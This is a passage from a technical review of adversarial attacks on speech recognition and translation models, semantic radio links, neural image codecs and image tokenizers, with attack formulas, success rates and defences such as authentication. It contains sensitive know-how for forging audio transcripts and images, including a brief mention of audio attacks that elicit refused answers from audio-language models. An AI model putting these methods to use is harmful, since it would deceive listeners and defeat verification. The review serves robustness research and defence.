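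Lingvo output the attacker's sentence exactly for all 1,000 altered recordings, but transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered ones without a mistake. Qin and colleagues also recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones. When played one recording at a time, the listeners reported background noise in 19% of unaltered recordings, 23% of masked attacks and 66% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When played two recordings to compare, they judged a masked attack identical to its original 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same file. The perturbation is therefore hard to notice but not quite inaudible, and a victim would rarely have the original to compare it with.

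### Current recognisers and translation models

Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, learned from a much larger and more varied collection of speech than these earlier systems. It copes well with accents and background noise, but not with chosen noise. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, attacked it without adding noise to the recording at all. They used one network, E, to turn speech into features that describe its sounds, and another, V, to turn features back into speech:

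altered recording = V(E(x) + δ)

The change δ could be up to a tenth of the overall size of the features. The attack was untargeted, and Liao and colleagues measured it by word error rate:

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript

On 999 English recordings, the attack raised Whisper-small's error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. The attack was built using that same model, so this is a white-box result. The altered recordings also misled models that were not used to build them, with error rates of 52.96% for Whisper-large and about 40% for two recognisers of a different design. Rebuilding the speech without the part of the objective that rewards mistakes gave Whisper-small an error rate of only 6.6%, so the rebuilding itself accounts for little of the increase.

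Adversarial training works fairly well against small changes to the waveform but gave almost no protection against the feature attack. One adversarially trained version of Whisper-small had an error rate of 8.69% under PGD, the attack that takes many short steps, but 71.26% under the feature attack. The rebuilt speech doesn't have to match the original closely sample by sample, so it falls outside the changes that the defence covers.

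Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from their originals. They also transcribed what they heard, which is a more useful test, and their error rate was 5.47%. Ten people is a small panel, but the gap between 5% and 75% is hard to attribute to chance.

Users of speech translation models can't notice a wrong translation if they don't know the original language. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) targeted Seamless and Canary, which generate translations one token at a time, as language models do. They had full access to both models and tried to make them output insults such as "Are you insane?". With a medium limit on the perturbation, the largest Seamless model produced the intended meaning in English in 52 of 60 tests. Perturbations optimised for English alone worked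 in Italian in only 14 of 60 tests. Optimising for English, Mandarin, German and French together raised this to 53, although Italian was not among the targets. The attack probably carries over to Italian because the model represents sentences in different languages in a similar way.

Liu and colleagues call these perturbations imperceptible, but that seems overstated. At the middle limit, the recordings scored about 1.4 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. At a tenth of that limit, the score rose to about 2.4, but the attack worked only 32 times out of 60. Twenty listeners preferred the perturbations to random noise of equal energy, but that standard is easy to meet.

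Other researchers have attacked audio-language models that answer spoken questions, sometimes to obtain answers the models would normally refuse to give. If such a model doesn't produce a transcript, the user has no written record of the misheard question.

### Playback through a loudspeaker

Carlini and Wagner's recordings worked only as files and failed when played aloud. A loudspeaker and a microphone each strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and walls add echoes. The usual remedy is to simulate many rooms and optimise the average result over all of them:

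minimise E over rooms r of loss(r(x + δ), t)

Here r(x + δ) is the altered recording as a microphone in room r would pick it up. Qin and colleagues optimised δ over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested it on 100 others. Their earlier masked attack never worked in these rooms. The new attack produced the exact target sentence over 60% of the time, or about 50% with masking added. But listeners now heard noise in 83% of the masked recordings, and Qin and colleagues never played any of them through a real loudspeaker.

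*Imperio* (2019) tested its attacks in real rooms against the older kind of recogniser, and they worked over distances of several metres. Attacks designed using simulated rooms worked better than those designed from measurements of the actual room, so an attacker would not need to visit it first.

Making neural recognisers output a chosen sentence this way has proved harder. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised an attack recording over more than 700 simulated rooms, then played it through a portable speaker and recorded it on a laptop. The best attack produced the exact target sentence in four of ten playbacks, and people could still hear it as noise. Without simulated rooms, the attack never worked. Oddly, masking seemed to help, since the same set-up without it failed in all ten playbacks. But the masked version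 took 11.5 hours to generate and the other took only one, so the extra optimisation may explain the difference. Each setting had only one attack recording, played ten times, so these success rates are rough.

Liao and colleagues had an easier goal, since any transcription error counted as a success. They played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker to smartphones, and the error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered recordings played the same way. They used only one indoor set-up, with the phone facing the loudspeaker.

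Liu and colleagues instead disguised the attack as music, which people in the room can hear but have no reason to suspect. They optimised the inputs to a music generator until the translation models translated its output as an insult. With a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, the attack worked in about 56% of tests across two models, two recording devices and several languages.

An attacker would ideally choose the transcribed sentence, play the recording aloud and go unnoticed, but none of these experiments achieved all three with altered speech. Protopopov's attack was audible, and Liao and colleagues' attack did not let the attacker choose the words.

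### Checks and processing

Like an altered photograph, an altered recording passes file and packet checks because software computes the checksums after the alteration. This is true even of FLAC, a lossless format that includes CRCs and a hash of the audio. A WAV file has no checksum by default.

When the attacker plays the sound through a loudspeaker, even a trusted hash of the original does not help. The victim's own device makes the recording, and two recordings of the same sound never match bit for bit, so comparing hashes would also reject unaltered speech. Having the device sign everything it records does not help either, because it would sign the attacker's music along with the conversation.

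Audio processing is more of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues applied several kinds of processing to their perturbed speech before Seamless translated it into English:

| Processing | Intended insult produced |
|---|---|
| None | 52 of 60 |
| Faint random noise | 45 of 60 |
| Removing frequencies above 6 kHz | 35 of 60 |
| MP3 at 64 kilobits per second | 27 of 60 |
| Resampling to 12 kHz | 21 of 60 |
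| Reducing each sample to 8 bits | 12 of 60 |

The processing is less useful than these figures suggest. Even when it prevented the insult, it rarely restored the correct translation. The average similarity between the output and the speaker's actual meaning was 0.03 without processing and never rose above 0.14 with it, on a scale where 1 is a match.

An attacker can also design a perturbation to survive processing. Carlini and Wagner made attacks that survived MP3 compression, but the perturbations had to be about 15 decibels louder, which makes their peaks between five and six times larger. Perturbations that are best hidden by masking may be the least likely to survive, because MP3 saves space by coding less precisely whatever a listener is unlikely to notice.

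Neural audio codecs rebuild speech from a short list of learned codes, which might remove a perturbation more thoroughly. Liao and colleagues did not test such a codec, but they tested AudioPure, a defence that regenerates recordings with a diffusion model. It cut Whisper-small's error rate under PGD from 61.06% to 8.38%. Under their own attack, the error rate fell only from 75.43% to 70.86%. Regeneration seems to remove noise that doesn't belong in speech, but their altered recordings resemble natural speech.

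### Speech sent over a learned radio link

In semantic communication, an attacker may not need the recording. *Robust Semantic Communications for Speech-to-Text Translation* describes DeepSC-S, a system that trains speech encoding and protection against channel noise together. As with DeepJSCC, an attacker can add a shaped radio signal to the legitimate one. *Towards Secure Semantic Transmission In the Era of GenAI* (2025) distinguishes this low-power attack from ordinary jamming, which overpowers the transmission with a much stronger signal.

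Hua and colleagues attacked speech systems of the DeepSC family in *Imperceptible and Targeted Physical Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Speech Semantic Communications* (2025). Xi and Zhu report in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) that the attack caused chosen transcription errors over realistic wireless channels and was nearly inaudible in the received speech. The channels may have been simulated, since researchers often call mathematical models of a channel "realistic". If the attack works on real equipment, it is worse than an attack on a file, because the speaker's device, the recording and the encoder can all be uncompromised.

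Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Shared Knowledge Interpretation in Semantic Communications*, accounted for the channel when calculating the perturbation. Xi and Zhu report that it degraded meaning more than conventional jamming under three standard channel models: plain random noise, fading caused by many reflections, and fading with one strong direct path. The use of these models suggests that the attack was tested in simulation. It is unclear whether the system carried speech. Xi and Zhu call it speech-oriented, but a review by Naqvi and Sohn describes an attack on text, using the gradients of a language model's word embeddings. The result supports the general claim that a shaped signal does more damage than plain jamming, but it is weak evidence about speech.

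A low-power attack may also avoid triggering a retransmission. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who degrade the meaning only slightly, so the receiver keeps the damaged message. Strong jamming would have made the receiver request another copy.

### How recordings differ from photographs

Ten seconds of speech contain 160,000 samples, about as many numbers as a typical image classifier's input, so an attacker can again combine many small changes. But Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to the recogniser's preprocessing and many recurrent steps, which make it far from linear. The method could still cause untargeted errors, and its best-known results on images are also untargeted, so some of the contrast may come from the harder goal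 of producing a chosen sentence rather than from sound itself.

A recogniser divides sound into short windows, and an attacker who plays a recording aloud can't control where the windows begin. Protopopov dealt with this by adding random lengths of silence during optimisation. Without the added silence, the success rate fell from four in ten to one in ten. Cropping a photograph causes a similar problem, but less often, because an attacker who supplies the image file can usually choose its framing.

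Masking thresholds also give audio researchers a better way to decide what counts as a small change. The threshold adapts to each recording, allowing large changes under loud speech and very small ones in a pause. The usual limit for images allows a change of eight grey levels everywhere, even though people would notice it much sooner in a clear sky than in dense foliage.

Scoring is harder for sentences than for labels. If the correct transcript is "do not send the money" and the recogniser drops "not", the meaning is reversed but the word error rate is only 20%. Writing "don't send the money" keeps the meaning but gives a rate of 40%, because one word has changed and another is missing. Liu and colleagues therefore used embedding similarity together with a score for whether the output implies the intended sentence. They set the thresholds using paraphrases of each target, so that a reworded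 insult would still count. An error rate of 75% almost certainly means that most of the message is lost, but smaller differences in word error rate are a poor guide to meaning.

Physical attacks are difficult with both images and sound. Qin and colleagues cite work in which altered images needed over sixteen times as much distortion to keep working in the physical world. Sound gives the attacker one advantage. A microphone records everything audible in the room, so the attacker can add sound to a conversation without touching the speaker or the device. *Imperio*'s attacks worked even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound, whereas an altered object must be in the camera's view.

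## Different pictures with the same compressed file

Standards bodies have begun to replace hand-designed image compression with neural codecs, whose encoder and decoder are neural networks. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) reports that two standards now exist, JPEG AI and IEEE 1857.11. Because a network produces the bits, encoding can go wrong before any checksum is computed.

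### How a neural codec works

An analysis network A turns the picture x into a list of numbers z, the latent. The encoder rounds each number to the nearest integer, and an entropy coder writes the resulting integers q as a string of bits b. The receiver recovers q exactly from b, and a synthesis network G turns q into a picture x′.

```
z  = A(x)
q  = round(z)
b  = code(q)
x′ = G(q)
```

The entropy coder saves space by giving likely values short codes. If the codec's probability model assigns a value probability p, that value costs about −log₂ p bits. A value with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a value with probability 1/1024 costs ten. Developers train the networks and the probability model together to minimise the rate-distortion objective

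average over pictures of [ −log₂ p(q) + λ · D(x, x′) ]

The first term is the length of the file and D is the distortion, often the mean squared error. A large λ penalizes distortion heavily, which gives better pictures and longer files, so developers train with several values of λ to get several quality settings. Rounding gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in z usually leaves q the same, so developers replace it during training with random noise between −½ and ½.

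The simplest codecs have a factorised prior, so they estimate the probability of each latent value independently of the others. A scale hyperprior adds a second, smaller pair of networks. One summarises the latent, and the other uses that summary, which is stored in the file, to predict how far each value is likely to lie from zero. The summary takes up some bits but usually saves more.

Every lossy codec compresses some different pictures to the same file. An uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 1,572,864 bits, and a codec that shrinks it 150 times leaves about 10,000, so there are far more possible pictures than possible files. This is harmless with JPEG because pictures that share a file normally look alike.

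### Making unlike pictures share a file

Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for pictures that look different but compress to the same file. They started with a source picture and a target picture, for example of two different faces, and altered the source until the codec compressed it to exactly the target's file.

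The two files are identical, so no hash or signature computed over them can tell the pictures apart, however strong the cryptography. The receiver gets every bit correctly, and the synthesis network decodes the file as usual, into a picture of the target. The failure occurs earlier, when the encoder maps the source picture to the same bits as the target. Hashing the uncompressed pixels would distinguish the two pictures, but a receiver who has only the lossy reconstruction can't recompute that hash.

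The most obvious use is fraud. Someone who signed the target's file could later produce the altered source and claim it was the original. A verifier who compressed the altered source and compared hashes would find a match, though one who also decoded the file would see a different face from the one in the picture.

Gradient descent can't minimise the difference between two files directly, because rounding and entropy coding leave no usable gradient. Madden and colleagues instead made the latents match before rounding:

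minimise ‖A(x) − A(t)‖, starting from x = s

where s is the source and t the target. This is enough because rounding removes small differences. If one of the target's latent values is 2.31, then any value between 1.5 and 2.5 gives the same integer, 2. Once all the integers agree, the entropy coder produces the same bits. A small average difference is not quite enough, since a single pair such as 2.49 and 2.51 rounds to different integers. The attack therefore compresses the picture after every step and stops as soon as the files are identical.

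Ordinary gradient descent failed to produce different pictures with the same compressed file. Either the latents never came close enough, or the source turned into the target, so the files matched but the pictures no longer differed. The researchers noticed that each pixel mainly affects its own neighbourhood in the reconstruction. If the attack may change every pixel, the easiest way to match the target's latent is to copy the target.

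They solved this by setting most of the gradient to zero. In the version that worked best, the attack could change only every third row of pixels. The other rows kept their original values, so the picture could not become the target.

A toy codec shows how changing the remaining third can be enough. Suppose a latent value is the sum of three neighbouring pixels, one from each of three rows. The target's pixels are 40, 40 and 40, and the source's are 50, 50 and 50. Leaving two source pixels at 50 and changing the third to 20 gives the target's sum, 120. If the codec also stored the difference between the first two rows and the third, the altered source would match the target's sum but not its difference. A codec that keeps more detail therefore gives the attacker fewer ways to match the target.

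### How often it worked

Madden and colleagues attacked two codecs with factorised priors and one with a scale hyperprior, using pictures from CelebA, ImageNet and Kodak. The ranges below cover all three datasets.

| Quality setting | Factorised priors | Scale hyperprior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% to 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 4% to 17% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 32% to 94% | 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% | 0% |

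The attack never worked on JPEG. The neural codecs compressed these pictures better than JPEG only below setting 5, so using settings of 5 and above to avoid the attack would lose that advantage. The scale hyperprior resisted the attack much better, perhaps because its summary has to match as well. Its highest collision rate, 33%, comes from Kodak, which has only 24 pictures, so it may represent just eight collisions.

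The two factorised codecs share a design but use different internal layers. Pictures that collided on one also collided on the other about 96% of the time for CelebA and 90% for ImageNet. No collisions transferred between either of these codecs and the scale hyperprior, in either direction. An attacker might therefore succeed using a codec similar to the victim's, but would need to know which family the victim's codec belongs to.

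The altered pictures were visibly noisy, so anyone who inspected one would have reason to be suspicious. Their average structural similarity (where 1 means identical) was between 0.71 and 0.75 to the source and between 0.11 and 0.18 to the target. These averages include failed attempts, so successful collisions may look better or worse. Measured by pixel distance, successful collisions on one factorised codec at setting 1 were between two thirds and four fifths as far from the source as from the target. The source is probably still recognisable in most of them, but the researchers did not ask people or a classifier to identify it.

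It is also unclear whether the images would still collide after being saved as ordinary 8-bit files. Saving them would round pixel values to whole grey levels, which would slightly change every latent value, and the published algorithm has no such rounding step.

Two standard attacks, PGD and one by Carlini and Wagner, produced no collisions. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the researchers limited how far PGD could change each pixel but set no such limit on their own attack. Loosening PGD's limit barely helped, though. When the limit was loose enough for 5% of attempts to succeed, structural similarity to the source had fallen to 0.02.

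### What the distance bounds prove

Madden and colleagues also try to explain mathematically why neural codecs are more exposed than JPEG. Conventional codecs use a transform that is orthogonal, or nearly so, which means that it preserves distances: two pictures are exactly as far apart as their lists of coefficients. The researchers model compression as keeping every coefficient above some threshold and discarding the rest. They also assume that all pixel values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If two pictures share a file, only their discarded coefficients can differ, and the root-mean-square difference per pixel satisfies

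D ≤ √2

This bound is almost uninformative, because √2 is also the typical distance between two unrelated pictures: the difference between two independent draws has variance 1 + 1 = 2. Their formula gives smaller values when compression is mild, about 0.95 at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 150, roughly what JPEG achieved on their pictures, it gives about 1.36, or 96% of the distance between unrelated pictures. The bound is this weak because it assumes that pixels are independent and random. A picture made of such pixels is pure static, which can't be compressed well. In real photographs a few large coefficients hold most of the content, so a codec discards comparatively little.

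JPEG's result has a simpler and better explanation. JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step size. If the step is 16 for every coefficient of a grey picture, then the corresponding coefficients of two pictures with the same file differ by at most 16. The transform preserves distances, so the pictures themselves differ by at most 16 grey levels in root-mean-square terms, which is too little to turn one face into another. In practice JPEG uses larger steps for fine detail, so textures can differ more than broad shapes.

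An analysis network need not preserve distances. To measure how strongly it can squeeze pictures together, the researchers define a contraction constant:

C = max over pictures x, y of ‖x − y‖ / ‖A(x) − A(y)‖

If two pictures are 100 units apart and their latents are only 1 unit apart, C is at least 100. For an orthogonal transform, C is exactly 1. The bound for a neural codec then becomes D ≤ √2 · C, and the researchers suggest designing codecs with a small C.

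The idea is sound, since collisions happen where very different pictures have nearly the same latent. But a loose upper bound leaves collisions possible without showing that they exist, and the researchers did not measure C for any codec. For these codecs it is probably infinite. Their analysis networks output fewer numbers than a picture contains, and any continuous function that does this must give some different pictures exactly the same output, which makes the denominator in C zero. A useful constant would have to cover only pairs of recognisable pictures. Training for a small value would also work against compression, which saves bits by ignoring differences.

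Another of their theorems is said to show that a large Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change, helps to prevent collisions. The proof gives a minimum distance between colliding pictures, and a larger constant lowers that minimum, so colliding pictures may be closer together. The minimum doesn't rule out collisions between distant pictures either.

### Lower precision as a defence

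The researchers found their defence by accident. Their attack produced no collisions until they switched off TF32, a faster but less precise mode of arithmetic on their graphics cards. They then proposed making the codec less precise by storing some latent values or network weights as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. When they repeated the attack at setting 1 on CelebA and ImageNet, its success rate was zero for all three codecs.

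They report no test against an attacker who adapts to the change, though there are good reasons to want one. Near the value 2, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.002 apart, while the interval that rounds to 2 is a whole unit wide, so 16-bit precision is easily enough to land inside it. The transfer results are also hard to reconcile with the defence. If more than 90% of collisions survive a switch to a different network, one would expect many to survive a change of precision in the same network. The lower precision may have disrupted the search without removing the collisions, in which case another method could still find them.

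An adaptive attacker could search at full precision and check each result on the 16-bit codec. The attack could aim for the middle of each rounding interval, which leaves a margin of half a unit for arithmetic error, rather than copy the target's latent values, some of which lie close to a rounding boundary. The attacker only needs the altered picture and the target to give the same bits as each other on the 16-bit codec, so the attack could still work even if, as Madden and colleagues argue, a full-precision codec produces different bits from the 16-bit one.

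Developers also lower precision to prevent decoding errors. Lu and colleagues explain that tiny differences in arithmetic between two machines can give the encoder and decoder different probability tables, which makes the decoder misread the file. Integer arithmetic avoids this. In their test codec, TinyLIC, using 8-bit integers for only the shared probability calculations increased file size by about half a percentage point at equal quality, and using them throughout increased it by about three points. A scheme that verifies pictures by compressing them again would also need the analysis network to be consistent across machines, or honest users would fail the check.

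### Inflated files and ruined reconstructions

Other attacks on neural codecs have simpler aims. *MALICE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes compressed files larger, which could exhaust a device's storage or network connection. The attack changes the picture slightly so that the probability model assigns low probability to its latent values, which then take more bits to encode. With full access to the codec and an average change of 7/255 per pixel value, the largest increase was to 56 times the normal file size. Without access, using a substitute network modelled on JPEG, the largest was to 1.95 times. The decoded picture usually remains recognisable, so the attack affects storage and bandwidth more than meaning.

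The worst case involved a codec that predicts each latent value from a hyperprior and from the values already decoded. Such a codec saves bits by predicting confidently, so its files grow sharply when the predictions are wrong. The factorised codecs make weaker predictions, and their files grew only 1.6 to 2.5 times. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the attacked inputs to the probability model one at a time with those from the clean picture, and found that the hyperprior was responsible for much of the increase.

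A codec that resists one attack may therefore be highly vulnerable to another. Codecs with factorised priors were the easiest to force into collisions, and their files were the hardest to inflate. The scale hyperprior resisted most collisions, but its files grew by a factor of 4.0 to 6.6 in Liu and colleagues' tests.

An attacker can also make the reconstruction bad. Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025), in *T-MLA*, did this by changing a picture's wavelet coefficients, which describe its detail at several scales. They replace each coefficient w with

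sign(w) · log(exp(|w|) + n) ≈ w + sign(w) · n · exp(−|w|)

where n is the perturbation the attack optimises. The factor exp(−|w|) keeps the change small where w is large, as it is at strong edges, where people would notice it. Across three codecs, altered pictures with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 50 to 55 decibels came out of the codec at about 24 to 26 decibels. In grey levels, a typical error of less than one became an error of 13 to 16, though compression alone accounts for some of that. The attacker needs full access to the codec, and saving the altered picture as an 8-bit file could remove much of so small a change.

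Wu and colleagues found that a type of normalisation layer in the synthesis network is one source of this amplification. This layer can't explain collisions, which happen in the analysis network. They also found that a perturbation built for one compression setting lost much of its effect at others. Attackers often don't know which setting a service will use, so the researchers optimised a single perturbation over all the settings.

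### JPEG AI

In *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024) tested three development versions of the standard (4.1, 5.1 and 6.1) alongside other neural codecs. They used six attacks with full access and, as a baseline, random noise. JPEG AI held up relatively well, and version 6.1 did better than 5.1. Attacks aimed only at picture quality also made files larger. Attacks built for one version often worked on others, so an attacker may not need the exact release a device runs. They built their attacks on JPEG AI's core network but tested them on the full codec with its extra filters, so an attack built against the full codec might do better.

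The same group's newer benchmark includes version 7.1. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025), in *NIC-RobustBench*, score damage with VMAF, an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 100, and report it in two ways. "Amplification" is how much less alike the clean and attacked pictures are after compression than before. "Extra loss" is how much more quality the codec loses on an attacked picture than on a clean one. Lower is better for both, and these are results for attacks that maximise reconstruction error:

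| Codec | Amplification | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Factorised prior | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, high operating point | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, base operating point | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 23.9 |

The two forms of JPEG AI rank sixth and eighth of thirteen codecs by amplification. The high operating point, which uses a more complex network than the base form, ranks third by extra loss, the measure Kovalev and colleagues used. It is more robust than the base form by both measures in the newer results, but the earlier study found it less robust, so it would be unwise to choose between the two forms based on robustness. These results do not cover collisions, which Madden and colleagues did not test on JPEG AI.

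The weakest codecs in the table are generative, meaning they invent plausible detail instead of storing it. Larger networks were also generally easier to attack. Within a family, the settings that compress most were the most robust, probably because they blur away the perturbation along with other fine detail. Collisions, however, occur only at these low-quality settings, because discarding detail lets more pictures share a file.

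Damage to the picture often left its meaning intact. Bychkov and colleagues ran an image classifier on the reconstructions and found that the attacks changed its accuracy by less than seven percentage points for all but one of 38 codec settings, where it fell by 18.7 points. These attacks targeted pixel error, so one designed to change the label would probably do more harm. Two standard attacks that only query the codec, without access to its internals, caused negligible damage even with 10,000 queries per picture.

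Among the defences, purifiers that clean the picture before compression worked best, but they introduce errors, and some codecs did better under attack without them. Flipping the picture before compression and back afterwards also seemed to help, which is surprising because an attacker who knows about a fixed flip can flip the perturbation too. Adversarial training may be a better option. Lu and colleagues found that two versions of it increased TinyLIC's file size on clean Kodak pictures by only about 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points at equal quality.

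Neural codecs can also change what a picture shows without any attack. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (2024) examines five neural compression schemes on three collections of pictures and finds details that look sharp and plausible but differ in meaning from the original. Viewers can tell that a heavily compressed JPEG has lost detail because they see blocks and blur, but they get no such sign when a neural codec invents a detail.

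## Image tokens replaced on the way to the receiver

An attacker can also change the latent in transit, without touching the photograph or the encoder. In the attack that Xi and Zhu describe, the sender encodes a picture of a cat correctly, an attacker on the path swaps its latent for another, and the receiver's decoder produces a natural-looking tiger. The received bits differ from the sent bits, so a bit-level check could detect the swap.

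### What a token format accepts

Xi and Zhu attacked discrete image tokenizers, which are neural codecs that describe a picture as a short list of entries from a fixed codebook. One of them is TiTok, which Yu, Weber and colleagues (2024) introduced in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation*. In its most compact form, TiTok's encoder turns a picture into 32 vectors and replaces each vector z with the nearest codebook entry:

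index = the i that minimises ‖z − cᵢ‖

The sender transmits only the indices, or tokens. The receiver looks up the entries in its own copy of the codebook and passes them to the decoder. The codebook has 4,096 entries, so each token takes 12 bits:

32 × log₂ 4,096 = 32 × 12 = 384 bits

That is 48 bytes for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which would take 196,608 bytes uncompressed.

The codebook has 4,096 (2¹²) entries, so every 12-bit pattern is a valid token, and each of the 2³⁸⁴ possible messages decodes to some picture. A program that opens a PNG file can reject one with a malformed header, but a program that reads these tokens can check only that it received 384 bits. A codebook with 3,000 entries would help catch accidental corruption, because 384 random bits would contain only valid tokens about once in 21,000 tries, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who would use valid tokens.

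Most of those messages presumably don't decode to convincing pictures. When Xi and Zhu added random noise to latents, the pictures came out blurred, distorted or covered in noise, which a viewer would easily notice. They think this is why earlier researchers largely overlooked attacks on the latent.

Damage to a single token may be harder to notice. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) tried all 4,096 codebook entries at one position in a TiTok picture and kept the one that changed the picture most. Many of the results still looked like valid images. An accidental error could therefore produce a plausible but wrong picture, which a CRC would help catch.

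### Choosing the replacement

Xi and Zhu assume that the codec is a public standard, as JPEG is, so the attacker has a copy of the encoder and decoder. The attacker can read and replace anything on the link but can't touch the sender's or receiver's device.

Their first method uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. The attacker mixes the intercepted latent z with random noise ε:

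noisy latent = √a · z + √(1 − a) · ε

The model then removes the noise, guided by the prompt "A photo of a tiger". The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original the result should keep, from almost nothing near 0 to most of the scene near 1. The model must have been trained on latents like those the receiver's decoder expects. An attacker without such a model could decode the picture, edit it with any image editor and encode it again.

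The second method needs no generative model. It uses CLIP, which turns both pictures and text into embeddings, to score how well the decoded picture G(z) matches the prompt. It then changes the latent step by step to raise the score:

L(z) = 1 − cos(embedding of G(z), embedding of the prompt)

z ← z − η · ∇L(z)

Here η is the step size. Unlike training, this procedure changes the decoder's input and keeps its weights fixed.

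An attacker needs neither diffusion nor steering for the simplest forgery. Anyone with the public encoder can encode a photograph of a real tiger in advance and send those 384 bits instead. No statistical test on the tokens could reliably expose the swap, because the genuine encoder produced them. Diffusion and steering matter when the forgery has to keep the rest of the scene, such as a security camera's view with one person removed.

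### From steered values back to tokens

Xi and Zhu's steering formula changes z continuously, but a digital link carries only tokens. Suppose two neighbouring codebook entries are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and steering moves a vector from (0.5, 0) to (1.9, 0). The attacker's decoder, given the unrounded vector, may already produce a different picture. But the nearest entry is (0, 0) until the vector passes (2, 0), so the attacker would still send the original token and the receiver would decode the original picture.

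Xi and Zhu don't explain how they convert the steered latent back to tokens. Lao Beyer and colleagues had already solved this problem for image generation. They round each vector to the nearest codebook entry before every decoding, then apply the resulting gradient to the unrounded vector as if no rounding had happened. Small updates in the same direction add up until the vector is closer to a different entry, and the final result is a list of valid tokens.

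Steering by a CLIP score closely resembles an adversarial attack on CLIP, so a high score doesn't prove that the picture shows a tiger. Lao Beyer and colleagues therefore also scored their pictures with SigLIP, a second text-image model that played no part in the steering. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. These results are for starting pictures paired with prompts at random:

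| | CLIP score | SigLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.12 | −16.2 | 25.2 |
| After steering the pixels | 0.59 | −14.4 | 262 |
| After steering the tokens | 0.36 | −0.3 | 20.7 |

Steering the pixels produced a higher CLIP score than steering the tokens, but it barely changed the SigLIP score and ruined the pictures. Steering the tokens improved the SigLIP score far more and kept the pictures realistic. Lao Beyer and colleagues suggest that rounding to the codebook stops the optimisation from acting like an adversarial attack. This is good evidence that the effect of steering can survive conversion to tokens, at least for TiTok.

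The method gave satisfactory pictures only with the 32-token TiTok. A version of VQGAN, which arranges its tokens in a grid, had an FID of 34.3, compared with 15.1 for TiTok when the starting picture was already somewhat related to the prompt. The method was also less successful when the starting picture was unrelated to the prompt. Random vectors gave better results than an unrelated photograph, so an attacker who wants to turn a picture of a cat into one of a ship might do better to start from random vectors.

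Speed could also be a problem. Xi and Zhu say their steering method enables real-time manipulation, but they report no timings. Lao Beyer and colleagues needed seven seconds per picture on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. That delay might go unnoticed for a single photograph but not for live video.

### Examples without success rates

Xi and Zhu tested four tokenizers, VQGAN, TiTok, One-D-Piece and IBQ, on 256-by-256-pixel images. They simulated an error-free digital link, so any change in the image came from the attack or the codec. They used diffusion to produce images of tigers, ships, green apples, cats, sheep and dogs. They used steering to produce images of dogs and tigers on all four tokenizers.

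Xi and Zhu publish only example pictures, without a success rate or the number of pictures they attacked. They say they also considered receivers that output labels, but they report no label accuracy. The examples show that the attack can work, but not how often. This matters most for VQGAN, because a few good pictures of dogs are consistent with the mostly poor results that Lao Beyer and colleagues found for a similar tokenizer.

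Xi and Zhu also say that the altered latents are hard to detect because they keep the statistics of legitimate ones, but they report no detection test. The steering objective rewards only similarity to the prompt, so it does nothing to preserve those statistics. Rounding makes every token valid, but the combination of tokens may still be atypical. The claim is more plausible for diffusion, which generates latents similar to those it was trained on.

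### Authentication as a remedy

The weakness is mostly an old one, although Xi and Zhu call it "fundamental and previously overlooked". An attacker on an unprotected link has always been able to replace a JPEG of a cat with a JPEG of a tiger. The newer part is that a small change to the tokens can alter the whole picture. Lao Beyer and colleagues changed the blur, lighting or sharpness of a whole picture by copying in a single token from another, even when the two pictures had different subjects. Changing a subject's pose this way worked less reliably. Altering twelve bits of a JPEG is more likely to leave visible damage.

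A CRC doesn't stop the attack, but a MAC does if the two devices are honest and keep their key secret. Xi and Zhu included no such check in their experiment. They argue that semantic communication systems lack one, and they suggest lightweight cryptography as future work.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* that designers can readily add conventional cryptography to a system that transmits bits. They recommend authenticated encryption, which combines encryption with a tag so that the receiver rejects manipulated content instead of decoding it. Xi and Zhu's error-free link is ideal for this, because pictures nobody has tampered with would always arrive unchanged and pass the check. *Semantic signatures* may be useful on noisier links, but *SignDeepSC* (2026) assumes a side channel that the attacker can't reach. If the link delivers tokens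 without errors, an ordinary hash sent over that side channel would be enough to expose the swap.

The main drawback is the added size. A 128-bit tag makes a 384-bit picture a third larger. Using one tag for ten pictures adds only 3.3%, but the receiver must then wait for all ten before it can check any of them.

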